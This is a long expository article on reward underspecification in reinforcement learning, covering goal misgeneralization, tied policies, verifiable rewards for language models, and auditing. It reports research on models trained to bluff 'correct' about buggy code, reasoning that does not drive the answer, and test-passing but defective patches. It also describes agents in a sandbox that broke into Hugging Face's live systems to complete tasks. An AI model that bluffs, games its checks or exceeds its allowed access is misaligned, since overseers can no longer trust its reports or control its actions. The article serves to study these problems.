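The standard example is CoinRun, a simple video game from *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018). A character starts at the far left of a level, avoids obstacles and collects a coin at the far right, which is the only reward. A policy that seeks the coin and a policy that runs to the right-hand end therefore earn the same reward on every level.

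In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), researchers trained an agent on such levels and then moved the coin to a random place. The agent still dodged obstacles competently, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end.

Later work measured how misleading a success rate can be. In *CoinRun* (2023), an agent trained on 100,000 levels collected the moved coin on 59.13% of test levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. The trained agent mostly picked up coins that happened to lie in its path, and it kept running right whenever it missed one. Its small advantage may come from being better at avoiding monsters and lava.

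More varied training helps. In the 2021 experiments, agents failed this way less often when a larger share of their training levels had randomly placed coins. The variety can be modest. In a replication described in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), agents trained with the coin anywhere in the rightmost 20% of the level learned to fetch it wherever it was placed.

A few unusual levels make the two strategies score differently, though perhaps only slightly. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) defines the dangerous situation as one where levels that distinguish the true goal from its stand-in are rare in training but common in deployment. Suppose the coin is out of the runner's path on 1% of training levels and 99% of deployment levels. An agent that always runs to the end loses at most 1% of the available reward in training but nearly all of it in deployment.

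The proposed remedy is to minimize the largest regret, where regret is the gap between a policy's score on a level and the best possible score there. This gives full weight to a loss on a rare level, which would barely change an average over levels. The method still needs some levels with the coin elsewhere.

CoinRun also shows a weakness in asking the designer which strategy she prefers. On the training levels, both strategies make the character run right and take the coin, so she would have no reason to prefer either. She would prefer one only after seeing a level with the coin in the middle, and she would have to suspect the problem already to think of building such a level.

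### Variety as a response to an uncertain reward

The CoinRun designers knew they wanted the agent to get the coin, but designers are often unsure which reward is right. GX-Chen, Anand and colleagues (2026) argue in *Using Reward Uncertainty to Induce Diverse Behaviour in Reinforcement Learning* that varied behavior is the rational response to this uncertainty.

Suppose a user asks a language model for a poem and is equally likely to want a funny one or a sad one. The reward is 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. A model that writes a funny poem with probability p scores 0.5p + 0.5(1 − p), which is 0.5 for every p, so all these policies tie. Now let the model write two poems, and count only the one the user likes better:

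0.5[1 − (1 − p)²] + 0.5[1 − p²]

This is 0.5 if the model always writes the same kind and 0.75 if it chooses by coin toss. The policies no longer tie, and the even split scores highest.

GX-Chen and colleagues call the general objective ROSA, for "Randomized Objectives, Set Actions". In its main form, it takes the best result among n attempts under each candidate reward and averages over the candidates:

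E[max(R(Y₁), …, R(Yₙ))]

R is a reward function drawn from the designer's distribution, and Y₁ to Yₙ are the attempts. If the candidate reward functions are equally likely and each favors a different single answer, the only optimal policy for any n of 2 or more gives each of those answers equal probability.

When one preference is more common than the other, the best mixture depends on the number of attempts, n. If 70% of users want a funny poem, the paper's formula gives 70% funny poems for two attempts and about 53% for eight. The share falls because extra attempts leave more room to serve the minority.

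They say that this variety doesn't reduce expected reward. That is true when the candidates are equally likely, but not in the 70% case. A user who reads only one poem gets the right kind 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58% of the time from the mixed model, and 70% of the time from a model that is always funny. The argument for variety depends on someone seeing several attempts and choosing among them, as an engineer comparing gaits can.

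Their criticism of older methods is more convincing. Some of these methods multiply the reward for each answer by how much it differs from the other answers in its batch. Suppose two good answers each earn 1 and a bad one earns 0. A policy that picks at random between one good answer and the bad one scores 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. A policy that gives the same good answer 95% of the time and the bad one otherwise scores 0.95 × 0.05, or about 0.05. The rule therefore ranks the first policy higher, even though it gives the bad answer ten times as often.

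GX-Chen and colleagues say ROSA ranks such policies correctly, and in this example it does. But it can also rank a less accurate policy higher. With four attempts and two equally likely rewards, a policy that gives each of the two good answers 30% of the time and the bad one 40% of the time scores 0.76, while one that always gives the same good answer scores 0.5. Ranking the first policy higher is sensible if users want different answers, but a mistake if any correct answer will do.

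In one experiment, a small network was trained on two rewards that were exact opposites. Their average was zero for every output, so the network learned nothing from ordinary training. With ROSA, it learned to satisfy each reward about half the time.

They also trained Gemma 2, a language model with 2 billion parameters, on math problems using four rewards. Each reward applied to correct answers within one length range, the shortest under 400 characters and the longest over 4,000. Ordinary training produced mostly answers of 400 to 1,600 characters, while ROSA produced answers in all four ranges with the same overall accuracy. These differences in style may well matter to readers, since a student may want every step and an engineer only the result.

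ROSA also helped when the uncertainty came from unreliable judges. Eight judges scored each answer, and only six, three or one of them had the right solution. ROSA handled the errors better than both ordinary training and methods that penalize disagreement between judges.

### The same behavior from different networks

The extreme case is policies that act identically and differ only internally. Gross, Betten and Spieker (2025), in *Translating the Rashomon Effect to Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*, looked for such policies in a simulation of a taxi that picks up passengers and must not run out of fuel. They calculated the best policy for completing five jobs, then trained 100 networks to copy it, changing only the random seed.

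Chance affects where the passengers appear, so watching a few runs can't establish that two policies behave identically. Gross and colleagues used software that works out every state a policy can reach on the task and the probability of every move between those states. The states and probabilities were the same for 82 of the 100 networks, and all of those 82 were certain to complete five jobs.

The researchers then measured how strongly each input influenced each network's choices. The rankings differed, with the fuel level mattering more than the taxi's east-west position in some networks and less in others.

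They took five of these policies and asked for more than five jobs. The table gives the probability of completing all of them.

| Policy | 5 jobs | 6 jobs | 7 jobs | 8 jobs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 2 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.23 |
| 3 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 4 | 1.0 | 0.875 | 0.176 | 0.0 |
| 5 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.94 | 0.0 |
| Majority vote | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.0 |

A likely reason is that the number of completed jobs is one of the inputs. The networks were trained only on examples of an expert completing five jobs, so training did not determine what they should do when the number was larger. These networks learned by imitation, but training on a reward also leaves behaviour undetermined in states that training never reaches. Gross and colleagues did not test whether the rankings of inputs predict which policy will fail first.

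A majority vote among the five policies matched the best of them up to seven jobs, which is useful when nobody can tell in advance which one is best. The researchers also considered every action that at least one of the five would choose. Taking the right one of these actions at each step completes even ten jobs with certainty, but the policies don't show which one is right, so finding it takes a further calculation.

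If the taxi's owner watched all five policies complete five jobs, she would have no reason to prefer one over another, but she would much prefer policy 2 to policy 3 if a shift might run to seven jobs.

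## Language models rewarded only for correct answers

Language models can earn the same reward for visibly different text, because developers often score only a small part of what a model writes.

A *verifiable reward* is one that a program computes by checking the output. For a math problem, the program compares the final answer with a stored one. For a coding problem, it runs tests. Puri, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Reaching Beyond the Mode*, give the usual formula:

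R = 1 if the answer matches the reference, and 0 otherwise

A model's score under this reward is its accuracy. The model usually writes out reasoning before it answers, but only the answer affects the reward.

In GRPO training, the model attempts each question several times, and each attempt's reward is compared with the group's average. If six of eight attempts are correct, the average is 0.75, so each correct attempt is 0.25 above it and each wrong one is 0.75 below. The six correct attempts get equal credit, even if one contains a clear proof and another a lucky guess after incoherent reasoning. If all eight are correct, none is above the average and the model learns nothing from that question, as Plyusov, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2026) note in *F-GRPO*.

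Models with equal accuracy can therefore differ in many ways without breaking the tie:

| Left unscored | How two tied models might differ |
|---|---|
| Reasoning | One shows steps that lead to the answer, the other restates the question |
| Stated confidence | One admits doubt, the other is always certain |
| Length | One needs 200 words, the other 2,000 |
| Readability of code | One writes a short function, the other a tangle that passes the same tests |
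| Side effects | One fixes the bug, the other also deletes a file that no test reads |

Developers have good reasons to accept these gaps. A program can grade millions of answers cheaply, and Plyusov and colleagues credit verifiable rewards with strong gains on reasoning tasks without human preference data. Programs are also less affected by style than human or model judges. A judge may give a wrong answer extra marks for being long or polite, but these qualities don't change the score when a program compares two numbers.

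A developer who adds a model judge to score reasoning or style risks training a model to produce what the judge rates highly, which might not be what the user wants. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, had the impression that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra was very good at producing what an AI grader would rate highly, though this is only one reviewer's opinion.

### Confidence

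Suppose two models are each right 70% of the time. One states 70% confidence in every answer, and the other states 100%. Anyone deciding which answers to double-check would prefer the first, but the right-or-wrong reward doesn't rank it higher, because both models score 0.7.

Puri and colleagues describe a *calibration reward*, introduced in 2025, that breaks the tie by subtracting the squared error of the stated confidence:

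R = c − (q − c)²

Here c is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and q is the stated confidence.

| Stated confidence | Reward if correct | Reward if wrong | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 1 − 0.3² = 0.91 | 0 − 0.7² = −0.49 | 0.49 |
| 100% | 1 | −1 | 0.40 |

If the model states confidence q and is right with probability p, its average penalty is (q − p)² + p(1 − p). Only the first term depends on q, and it is smallest when q equals p, so the model does best by stating its true chance of being right. Its average reward is then p², which increases with p, so the model still gains by giving the answer most likely to be correct.

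The same reward also gives different scores to models that are equally well calibrated on average. A third model could also have 70% accuracy but state 100% confidence in every correct answer and 0% in every incorrect one. It would have no squared error and score 0.70. This model would be far more useful than one that states 70% confidence in every answer, but the right-or-wrong reward gives all three models the same score.

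### Guessing and bluffing

The right-or-wrong reward does worse when a model can decline to answer. It gives 0 for both "I don't know" and a wrong answer, so any guess with some chance of being right scores higher on average than declining.

If a reward gives 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, a model that answers every question and gets 70% right scores 0.70 on average. A more cautious model that gets 65% right and 5% wrong, and responds "I don't know" to the other 30%, scores 0.65. A doctor would probably prefer the cautious model, but the reward ranks it lower, and further training would push it toward guessing.

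Subtracting a penalty λ for each wrong answer can put the cautious model ahead of the guesser. With λ = 1, the guesser scores 0.70 − 0.30 = 0.40 and the cautious model scores 0.65 − 0.05 = 0.60. If a model has probability p of being right on a question, answering scores p − λ(1 − p) on average, so it beats abstaining only if λ is below p/(1 − p). For a model with a 70% chance of being right, λ must be below about 2.3.

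Too large a penalty for wrong answers causes the opposite problem, in which the model rarely answers. In *Honesty Is a Race*, Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) trained a small model on school math problems. At first, 70% of its answers were right. With a penalty of roughly 3, it kept answering most problems. With a penalty of roughly 9, it answered at most 3% of them by the end of training, in both runs. At that penalty, a guess is worth making only if it is at least 90% likely to be right, so the model had learned the behavior the reward favored.

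Bottman and Oblomkov are mainly interested in questions where a program can check one answer but not its opposite. Suppose a developer asks a model whether a Python function is correct. If the model answers "buggy", it can supply an input on which the function fails, and running the function confirms the claim. No set of tests can confirm "correct" in the same way, because the function might fail on an input nobody tried. If the model is rewarded for answering "correct" whenever the tests find nothing wrong, it is also rewarded for bluffing, which here means answering "correct" about a buggy function that the tests miss.

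Let the bluff earn b and a valid counterexample earn r, and suppose the model's counterexamples are valid with probability p. The bluff earns b every time, while an honest attempt earns pr on average. GRPO reinforces whichever does better within a group of attempts, so honesty should survive if

pr / b > 1

If both rewards are 1 and p is 0.7, the honest attempt earns 0.7 on average, so training favors the bluff. The developer would have to set the reward for a counterexample above 1.43 to reverse this.

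They tested the rule in seven conditions: four with logic puzzles, two with code and one with the math problems. For code, they rewarded the verdict "correct" without running any tests, so each buggy function represented one that real tests would miss. A run counted as collapsed if the model gave the honest verdict in at most 20% of the cases where it could bluff. No run with a ratio above 1 had collapsed by the end. In two conditions, runs with ratios slightly below 1 had not collapsed either.

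Whether honesty survived depended on what the model was rewarded for. The checker gave a reward of r only for an argument that a program had confirmed. The lottery gave r at random, with a probability equal to the model's success rate before training, so the starting model had the same expected reward under both. At a ratio of 0.95 on one set of logic puzzles, honesty under the checker fell to between 6% and 48% in four runs, then recovered to between 68% and 85%. Honesty collapsed in all four lottery runs. The checker rewarded better arguments, which raised the success rate from 0.77 to about 0.87 and lifted the ratio above 1, whereas the lottery gave no extra reward for improvement.

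A very large reward for honesty also made the two code models call more correct functions buggy. At a ratio of 2, they called correct functions correct 79% and 78% of the time, about as often as before training. At a ratio of 3, they did so 45% and 52% of the time. Training on buggy functions had made them more likely to call any function buggy, even a correct one.

The models that collapsed on the logic puzzles still distinguished the two kinds of puzzle internally. Before training, the researchers fitted a simple classifier to the model's internal activations. In ten collapsed models, this classifier still scored the correct puzzle in a random pair higher 92% to 99% of the time.

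Where a program can check both verdicts, the developer can reward only proven ones, and the logic models trained this way stayed at least 90% honest. This isn't possible for code. Bottman and Oblomkov suggest starting with a high ratio and lowering it once the model has improved, which kept one model at least 67% honest on harder puzzles. The same model was 4% to 15% honest when trained at the lower ratio from the start. The models were small, and the researchers left out a standard rescaling step in GRPO that would move the threshold, so a developer shouldn't assume that a ratio just above 1 is safe.

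### Reasoning that the answer doesn't need

People often read a model's written reasoning to decide whether to trust its answer. In *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) tested whether rewarding a model for correct answers makes its reasoning useful for this purpose.

Their first measure, the *causal importance of reasoning* (CIR), is how much the answer depends on the reasoning. They cut the reasoning off after each token and made the model answer immediately. If the model gives its eventual answer the same probability after the first few words as after the full reasoning, the rest of the reasoning had no effect. CIR averages the difference over all the cuts, and is 0 if cutting never matters.

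The second measure, the *sufficiency of reasoning* (SR), tests whether someone else could follow the reasoning. Another model, GPT-4o-mini, reads the reasoning with the final answer removed, once with the question and once without. SR is the share of cases in which GPT-4o-mini reaches the same answer both times. This standard is lenient because reasoning with missing steps can pass.

Yu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B, a model with 3 billion parameters, on 40 tasks from ReasoningGym, a collection of puzzles and math problems. Training improved accuracy, but CIR fell on 19 of the 40 tasks and SR on 17. On geometry problems, the model learned to write out slopes and equations that led to its answer. On problems about rotating and cropping a grid of numbers, it often just restated the instructions before giving the result.

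They then repeated the training with models that had to answer without writing any reasoning. On tasks where both measures had ended below 0.15, the models that reasoned were about 5 percentage points less accurate than those that didn't. On the other tasks, reasoning raised accuracy by 18 points. So the empty reasoning seems to have appeared on tasks where the model didn't need to reason in writing. It does little harm to accuracy, but it would mislead a user who took it for an explanation.

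Tasks that began with low CIR or SR tended to end that way. This fits the earlier result that the starting policy influences which of several equally rewarded behaviors remains after training.

Adding either measure to the reward produced models about as accurate as those trained on answers alone, but with higher CIR and SR. This is the study's most direct evidence of a missing ranking, because the two kinds of model scored almost the same on the answer check. A model could raise its SR by copying the question into its reasoning, but SR had still improved when the researchers deleted paraphrases of the question and measured again.

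Showing the model 64 worked examples before reinforcement learning raised both measures on eight tasks where they had fallen almost to zero. CIR rose from about 0.05 to 0.4, and SR from below 0.1 to about 0.65. Accuracy also rose, from around 30% to at least 50%, so the improvement in reasoning on these tasks was not only a matter of presentation.

Most of the tasks were puzzles, and the main model was small. Harder problems may force a model to use its reasoning. In the same experiments, both measures reliably rose on tasks where accuracy improved by more than 50 points.

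### Shorter answers at the same accuracy

Length is easier to measure and simple to include in the reward. Ayoub, Asadi and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning*, multiplied the reward for a correct answer by γ^K, where K is the number of tokens in the reasoning. A γ slightly below 1 breaks the tie between long and short correct solutions in favor of the short ones, as does the length penalty discussed in *The Policy Cliff*.

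The discount has to be mild. Suppose one model is right 75% of the time after 400 tokens, and another is right 70% of the time after 100. With γ = 0.9999, the first model scores 0.72 and the second 0.69. With γ = 0.999, they score 0.50 and 0.63, so the less accurate model scores higher. Ayoub and colleagues prove that, for a finite set of policies and any γ close enough to 1, the best policy has the highest possible accuracy and, among policies that accurate, the shortest successful solutions. How close γ must be depends on the problem.

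The results with ordinary and discounted training were as follows.

| Test | Model | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, discounted | Tokens, ordinary | Tokens, discounted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school math) | Qwen2.5 7B | 91.1% | 91.1% | 218 | 170 |
| GSM8K | Llama 3 8B | 80.9% | 81.1% | 125 | 109 |
| MATH (competition math) | Qwen2.5 7B | 64.8% | 64.6% | 491 | 385 |
| MATH | Llama 3 8B | 24.5% | 24.8% | 328 | 258 |
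| Olympiad problems | Phi-4 | 36.9% | 35.7% | 1,060 | 708 |

On GSM8K, the discounted models' answers were 22% and 13% shorter, with almost exactly the same accuracy. The accuracies match partly because the researchers considered only discounted runs that were as accurate as ordinary training on the training problems, then picked the one with the shortest answers. The table reports separate evaluations, so the reduction in length is real, but a developer who picked γ without such a search might lose accuracy.

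They discounted only the reasoning. When they discounted the whole response on GSM8K, accuracy dropped by 0.5 to 1 percentage point, partly because the model sometimes left zeros off the end of large numbers.

A shorter solution takes less compute to generate, but it may be harder to check. Yu and colleagues found that CIR and SR also tended to rise on tasks where reasoning grew longer during training. Ayoub and colleagues measured neither, so it is unclear whether their models dropped padding or steps a reader would have wanted.

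### One correct solution or several

A model can also lose alternative solutions without losing accuracy. Plyusov and colleagues measured this with *pass@256*, the share of problems a model solves at least once in 256 attempts. On a set of competition problems, a model trained with eight attempts per question was more accurate on its first attempt than one trained with two, but had a lower pass@256.

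Their explanation is the one given earlier for the rarer of two correct answers: nothing reinforces a solution that is missing from the group. Suppose a model is right half the time, and one unusual correct solution has a probability of 0.05. The chance that a group contains both right and wrong answers, and so changes the model, but misses the unusual solution is

(1 − 0.05)^N − (0.5 − 0.05)^N − (1 − 0.5)^N

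for N attempts. This is 45% for two attempts, 66% for eight and 19% for 32. Groups of two often produce no update at all, and groups of 32 usually include the rare solution. Groups of eight are the worst of the three.

Larger groups take more compute, so Plyusov and colleagues kept the group size at eight attempts and reduced the weight of questions the model already answers well. With Qwen2.5-7B, average pass@256 on math tests rose from 64.1% to 70.3%.

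To encourage variety directly, Puri and colleagues had the model list several answers and rewarded it for each correct one. On a medical data set where several diagnoses could fit the same symptoms, 79% of the listed diagnoses were correct, compared with 62% when an ordinary model was sampled three times. However, accuracy for a single answer fell from 50% to 42%. A doctor drawing up a list of possibilities might accept the lower single-answer accuracy, but a user who reads only the first answer probably wouldn't.

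### Agents that ignore conduct

Language models increasingly work as agents, which run commands and change files as well as answer questions. Developers often train and test these agents in a sandbox, an isolated computer environment, where a program checks only whether the agent completed its task. A careful agent and a reckless one get the same score if breaking rules never helps complete a task, but the reckless agent scores higher if some tasks can be completed only by breaking a rule.

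Brennan, Lo and Zhao (2026), in *Alignment by Socialization*, model this concern mathematically as a process of selection. Copies of an agent repeatedly choose between completing a task and following a rule of conduct. Those that choose the rewarded action multiply, and the rest disappear. In a sandbox that rewards only the task, the fastest-growing population is one whose copies always choose the task. This holds whatever objectives the agents started with, because selection acts only on what they do.

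Suppose these agents move to a setting where people reward the task in 80% of rounds and good conduct in the other 20%. Every copy faces the same outcome in a given round, so the whole task-only population dies out the first time people reward conduct. On average, this happens in the fifth round.

The sandbox result is convincing, though it follows almost directly from the assumption that only rewarded behavior survives. The extinction result depends on a harsher assumption, that one shared event removes every copy that chose the task. If each copy faced an independent outcome, always choosing the task would again give the fastest growth, even if conduct were rewarded 20% of the time. Real developers can also retrain an agent after a violation. The model is therefore better evidence about what a sandbox selects for than about what would happen to the agents later.

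Brennan and colleagues relate their model to an incident at OpenAI in the summer of 2026. About 1,200 agents each received a cybersecurity task with one measure of success, but 30% to 40% of the targets could not be solved in the intended way. About 700 agents took part in breaking into the live systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The incident fits the pattern of agents breaking rules to pursue a task, but Brennan and colleagues caution that it doesn't establish how the agents acquired that behavior.

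### Code that passes the tests

Software offers a good check on verifiable rewards, because project maintainers routinely judge code that has already passed its tests. METR (2026), an organization that evaluates AI models, asked four maintainers of three open-source projects to review 296 patches written by AI. The patches addressed issues from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark that uses automated tests to grade fixes for real software problems. Of these, 265 had passed the tests and 31 had failed. The maintainers also reviewed 47 patches by human programmers that the projects had previously accepted. They didn't know who had written each patch.

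The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human patches, so their judgments were strict, noisy or both. METR adjusted for this by treating 68% as a full score. Even after that adjustment, maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI patches that passed the tests, and they scored the models 24 percentage points lower on average than the automated grader did.

Some rejections were about readability or the project's conventions. Others were for patches that passed the tests but broke something else or didn't fix the problem. GPT-5 had 61 passing patches and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had 63 from the same 95 issues, but METR found GPT-5 substantially weaker on code quality than the Claude models.

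The study may understate what AI can do. Each model had one attempt and no feedback, whereas human programmers usually revise their work after review. METR thinks better prompting could fix many of the problems. The newest model was from late 2025, and later ones may do better.

Tests can also be too strict. OpenAI points out that programmers often write tests to confirm one particular change, and these tests can reject a different solution that works. But when maintainers in a METR study reviewed patches that had failed the tests, covering 27 issues, they disagreed with the grader on only one.

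Maintainers' approval would also be an imperfect reward, because maintainers miss things. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) examined changes that AI agents wrote to make software faster and that maintainers accepted. Of 30 such changes, nine brought no significant gain or made the software slower. In 17 of 28 cases, the tests supplied with the change also passed on the old code, so passing them couldn't show that the change had worked.

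*Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) followed 6,774 accepted contributions by AI agents and found that the odds of a later fix were 1.62 times those for human contributions in the same projects. The contributions that later needed fixing looked almost the same as the others when maintainers accepted them. Some differences in code quality appear only with use, so they are hard to include in a reward computed right after the code is written.

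### A parallel from benchmarks

A similar gap between test scores and human standards appears when researchers evaluate finished models. The research group Epoch AI, which combines many benchmarks into a single index, gave Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and four other models tasks from its own work. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of the six, including the two at the top of the index, met the standard Epoch expects of its employees.

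This result shows that a model can lead on benchmarks and still fall short of what an employer expects. Training on correct answers may or may not have caused the shortfall, since the index is built from benchmark scores, not training rewards.

Models with similar scores on an index can also have opposite strengths. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee compared two slightly older models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, which scored 166 and 164 on the same index. Astra set a record in math, while Fable led in software engineering by 167 to 164. However, *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that these two models scored 65% on average on Epoch's own work tasks, so the near tie on the index did not hide a large gap in their overall performance at work.

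## Detecting hidden differences and choosing among tied policies

Couriers A and B have the same true average of 10. Extra runs bring B's measured average closer to that value, so they will not separate the couriers by their averages. If the company keeps whichever courier has the higher measured average, it is choosing by luck.

The company can tell the two policies apart from the same runs if it looks at each run's return. Twenty runs of B include at least one failure about 99% of the time. Rarer failures take more runs to detect. To have a 95% chance of seeing a failure that happens once in a thousand runs, the company needs about 3,000 runs.

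Averages can also hide which system did better on each task. In a five-task example from Diaz (2026), *Offline Preference-Based Trajectory Evaluation*, one system solves all five tasks in 7.2 steps on average, and the other solves four in 7.75. The second system is faster on each of the four tasks it solves, even though the first has the better success rate and average speed. Across several benchmarks for AI agents, two systems tied on about 75% of individual tasks when only success counted, and on about 35% when they were compared by how quickly each made progress.

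Courier C gets the same return as A on every run and takes just as long, so neither method distinguishes them. To tell them apart, the company has to change the conditions or look at the couriers' behavior directly.

Changing the conditions works best when the tester can guess what matters. *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that in the video game Breakout, changing the brick color badly hurt the performance of agents trained with two algorithms but barely affected agents trained with two others. Recoloring the walls affected none of them. A tester with no good guess can make changes at random. *ICU-Sepsis* (2024), a simulated treatment problem built from hospital records, includes a test that removes each permitted action with some probability and repeats this 32 times per policy. A policy that depends on a few actions should do well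 in some repetitions and badly in others.

### Comparing actions in the same state

Another approach is to compare the actions both policies take in the same state. *SR-Reward* (2025) did this for two policies that controlled a simulated hand opening a door and had similar average returns. Their actions largely matched on observations from 50 recorded runs, so policies with nearly equal scores can also behave similarly.

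Hussing, d'Aliberti and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior-Consistent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, quantify this comparison by averaging the difference between two policies' action probabilities over the states that policies from the same algorithm visit. They also try to reduce this difference during training. Their agents choose actions with probability proportional to exp(Q/α), where Q is the estimated value of an action and a larger α makes the choice more random. If α is at least 1/κ times the largest gap between two runs' Q values, the KL divergence between the two policies is at most 2κ. A run has no access to another run's Q values, so the method uses the disagreement between the run's own two critics in place of that gap.

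On 18 simulated control tasks, this reduced the differences between runs by up to two orders of magnitude at similar returns, though training needed somewhat more experience. A designer who changes a reward can then be more confident that a change in behavior comes from the reward and not the random seed. But every run might still learn the same bad behavior, such as driving through the flower beds.

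The designer also can't tell from a number whether she would mind the difference. *I Don't Think So* (Amitai and Amir, 2021) presents a way to show it to her. The program runs one agent and checks at every step what the other would do. When the two choose different actions, it lets the second agent control the actions for several steps, records both branches, and returns to the point where they split. It then repeats the process with the roles reversed and makes short videos of the most important disagreements.

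They tested the videos on 74 people, who picked the better of two agents in the game Frogger. Participants did better with these videos than with clips chosen separately for each agent, even when the agents' average scores were as close as 55,000 and 50,000. In a second study, 45 people compared driving styles on a highway. The videos had a clear advantage in only one of those comparisons, partly because the separately chosen clips in that comparison happened to be misleading.

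The program ranks disagreements poorly when policies are tied. It gives priority to disagreements whose two branches end in states that the agents themselves value very differently. After A and C part ways at a flower bed, they end up equally far from the office, and neither agent's estimates include flowers. The disagreement would get an importance of about zero, and the company would probably never see the clip. A better ranking would compare the branches on things the reward leaves out. *Contrastive Explanations for Comparing Preferences of Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2021) records the state in which each branch ends, so the company could compare those states.

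Courier D can't be caught this way at all, since it never disagrees with A. It takes noise in the parameters to expose it.

### When the difference is hard to find

Comparing policies' actions in the same state reveals a difference only if the tester picks a state where the policies act differently. Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2026) prove in *Auditing Near-Optimal Policies Can Be Exponentially Hard* that finding such a state can take almost as many attempts as there are candidate states.

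Suppose an auditor knows that a robot is using one of 1,000 policies but doesn't know which. Each run starts at a junction and enters one of 1,000 long branches at random. Every step earns the same reward whatever the robot does, so all the policies are optimal. Policy 1 does something distinctive only on branch 1, policy 2 only on branch 2, and so on. The auditor can name any state and learn exactly what the robot would do there.

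A query on branch 37 reveals only whether the robot is using policy 37. After n queries on different branches, the auditor has found the policy with probability n/1,000. Otherwise, 1,000 − n candidates remain and the auditor has to guess. The overall chance of success is

n/1,000 + (1,000 − n)/1,000 × 1/(1,000 − n) = (n + 1)/1,000

For a 90% chance, n must be at least 899. If each query could halve the list, ten would be enough. Watching ordinary runs instead would take about 2,300 runs, because the robot often enters a branch the auditor has already seen.

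The result depends on each query ruling out few candidates. If, in every state, all but at most b of the M candidates act alike, the chance of success after n queries is at most (nb + 1)/M. With 1,000 candidates, a 90% chance of success therefore requires at least 899 queries when b = 1 and at least 90 when b = 10.

Having many tied policies doesn't by itself make auditing hard. An eight-by-eight grid has 3,432 shortest routes between opposite corners, but an auditor can identify the robot's route in 14 queries by asking what it does at the start, following that move, and asking again at each new square. The first answer eliminates half the routes. Auditing is also easy if someone already has a short list of states that distinguishes all the candidates.

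Shihab and colleagues built the hidden-branch example to be hard, and nobody knows how often trained policies resemble it. Their bound also assumes an auditor who can only query one state at a time, whereas the software that Gross and colleagues used on the taxi policies worked through every state a policy could reach. Doing so requires a full model of the environment.

### Adding terms to the reward

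A company that has found the difference between two trained couriers can keep the one it prefers. For A and B, it could use a lower confidence bound or train for lower risk. A search for diverse policies can give it more couriers to choose from. If it wants future training to favor the same behavior, it has to build that preference into the training process.

The obvious way to break the tie is to add a term to the reward, such as the 5-point penalty for damaging a flower bed. This separates C from A, but it also sets how much delay the courier will accept to avoid damage. At half a point per minute, 5 points equal ten minutes, so the courier would take a nine-minute detour to avoid crushing one tulip. A penalty of 0.05 would also break the tie, but if steering around the beds took 12 seconds, which loses 0.1 points, the courier would drive through them again.

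Each added term has a weight that the designer can set wrongly, and the weights interact. In *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer*, Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan (2018) explain that adjusting the reward to fix the behavior in one environment usually breaks it in another.

One method lets the designer write a separate reward for each environment. Software then looks for a single set of weights under which the behavior produced by each reward would be good in its own environment. In tests on grid navigation and on a robot arm that had to move around a person and fragile objects, people took 51.4% less time on average than when they wrote one reward for all the environments at once. The gap between the resulting behavior and the best possible behavior in new environments was also 69.8% smaller. The method helped most when each environment contained only some of the relevant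 features.

In the grid study, participants saw the ideal route and only had to find weights that reproduced it. This is a fair test of whether people can tune weights, but the parcel company's problem arose earlier, when nobody thought of flowers. Writing a separate reward for each park may also help people notice flowers, if one of the parks has many of them.

### Constraints and tie-breakers

If the company cares about flowers only when deliveries are equally good, it can keep two separate rewards instead of setting an exchange rate between flowers and deliveries. A *lexicographic* rule ranks policies by their score on the first reward and uses the second only to break ties. With a constraint, the company instead requires a minimum score on one reward and maximizes the other.

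Skalse and Abate prove that a rule that ranks policies by their scores on several rewards generally can't be expressed as a single Markov reward, which an ordinary algorithm could optimize. They show in Theorem 1 that if a single Markov reward ranks all policies as any such rule does, then so does some weighted sum of the original rewards. To prove that a rule can't be expressed as one reward, it is therefore enough to show that no weighted sum gives the same ranking.

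Let J₁ be the delivery score and J₂ be minus the share of runs that damage a bed. Courier A scores 10 and 0, and C scores 10 and −1. The lexicographic rule ranks A above C, so the sum J₁ + wJ₂ can match it only if w is positive. Suppose a slower version of A also spares the flowers but scores 10 − w/2 on delivery. The rule ranks it below C because C delivers better, but the sum ranks it above C because 10 − w/2 is more than 10 − w. This happens for every positive w, however small, so no weight makes the sum reproduce the lexicographic ranking.

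The exceptions are cases where the second reward hardly matters, such as when the two rewards always agree or always disagree. Constraints fail in the same way unless the two rewards agree or the constraint makes no difference because all policies meet it or none exceeds it.

The theorem is about ranking all policies. If the designer only needs the *best* policy to be right, a small enough w works in a finite environment, much as a mild discount led Ayoub and colleagues' models to produce short solutions without losing accuracy. Skalse and Abate reply that training rarely finds the best policy in a complex environment, so the order of the others matters too. Special algorithms already exist for lexicographic rules and constraints, and they sketch a general one that follows the gradient of any smooth function of the scores.

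In practice, a strict tie-breaker rarely applies, because measured scores are almost never exactly equal. If C scores 10.01 and A scores 10.00, the rule picks C regardless of how many flowerbeds each one damages. The company can fix this by accepting any courier that scores at least 9, then choosing the one that damages the fewest beds. This doesn't require an exchange rate between points and beds, only a limit on how many points the company would give up. But training may then produce a courier that loses a full point to save a single tulip.

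#### Rules about what an agent could do

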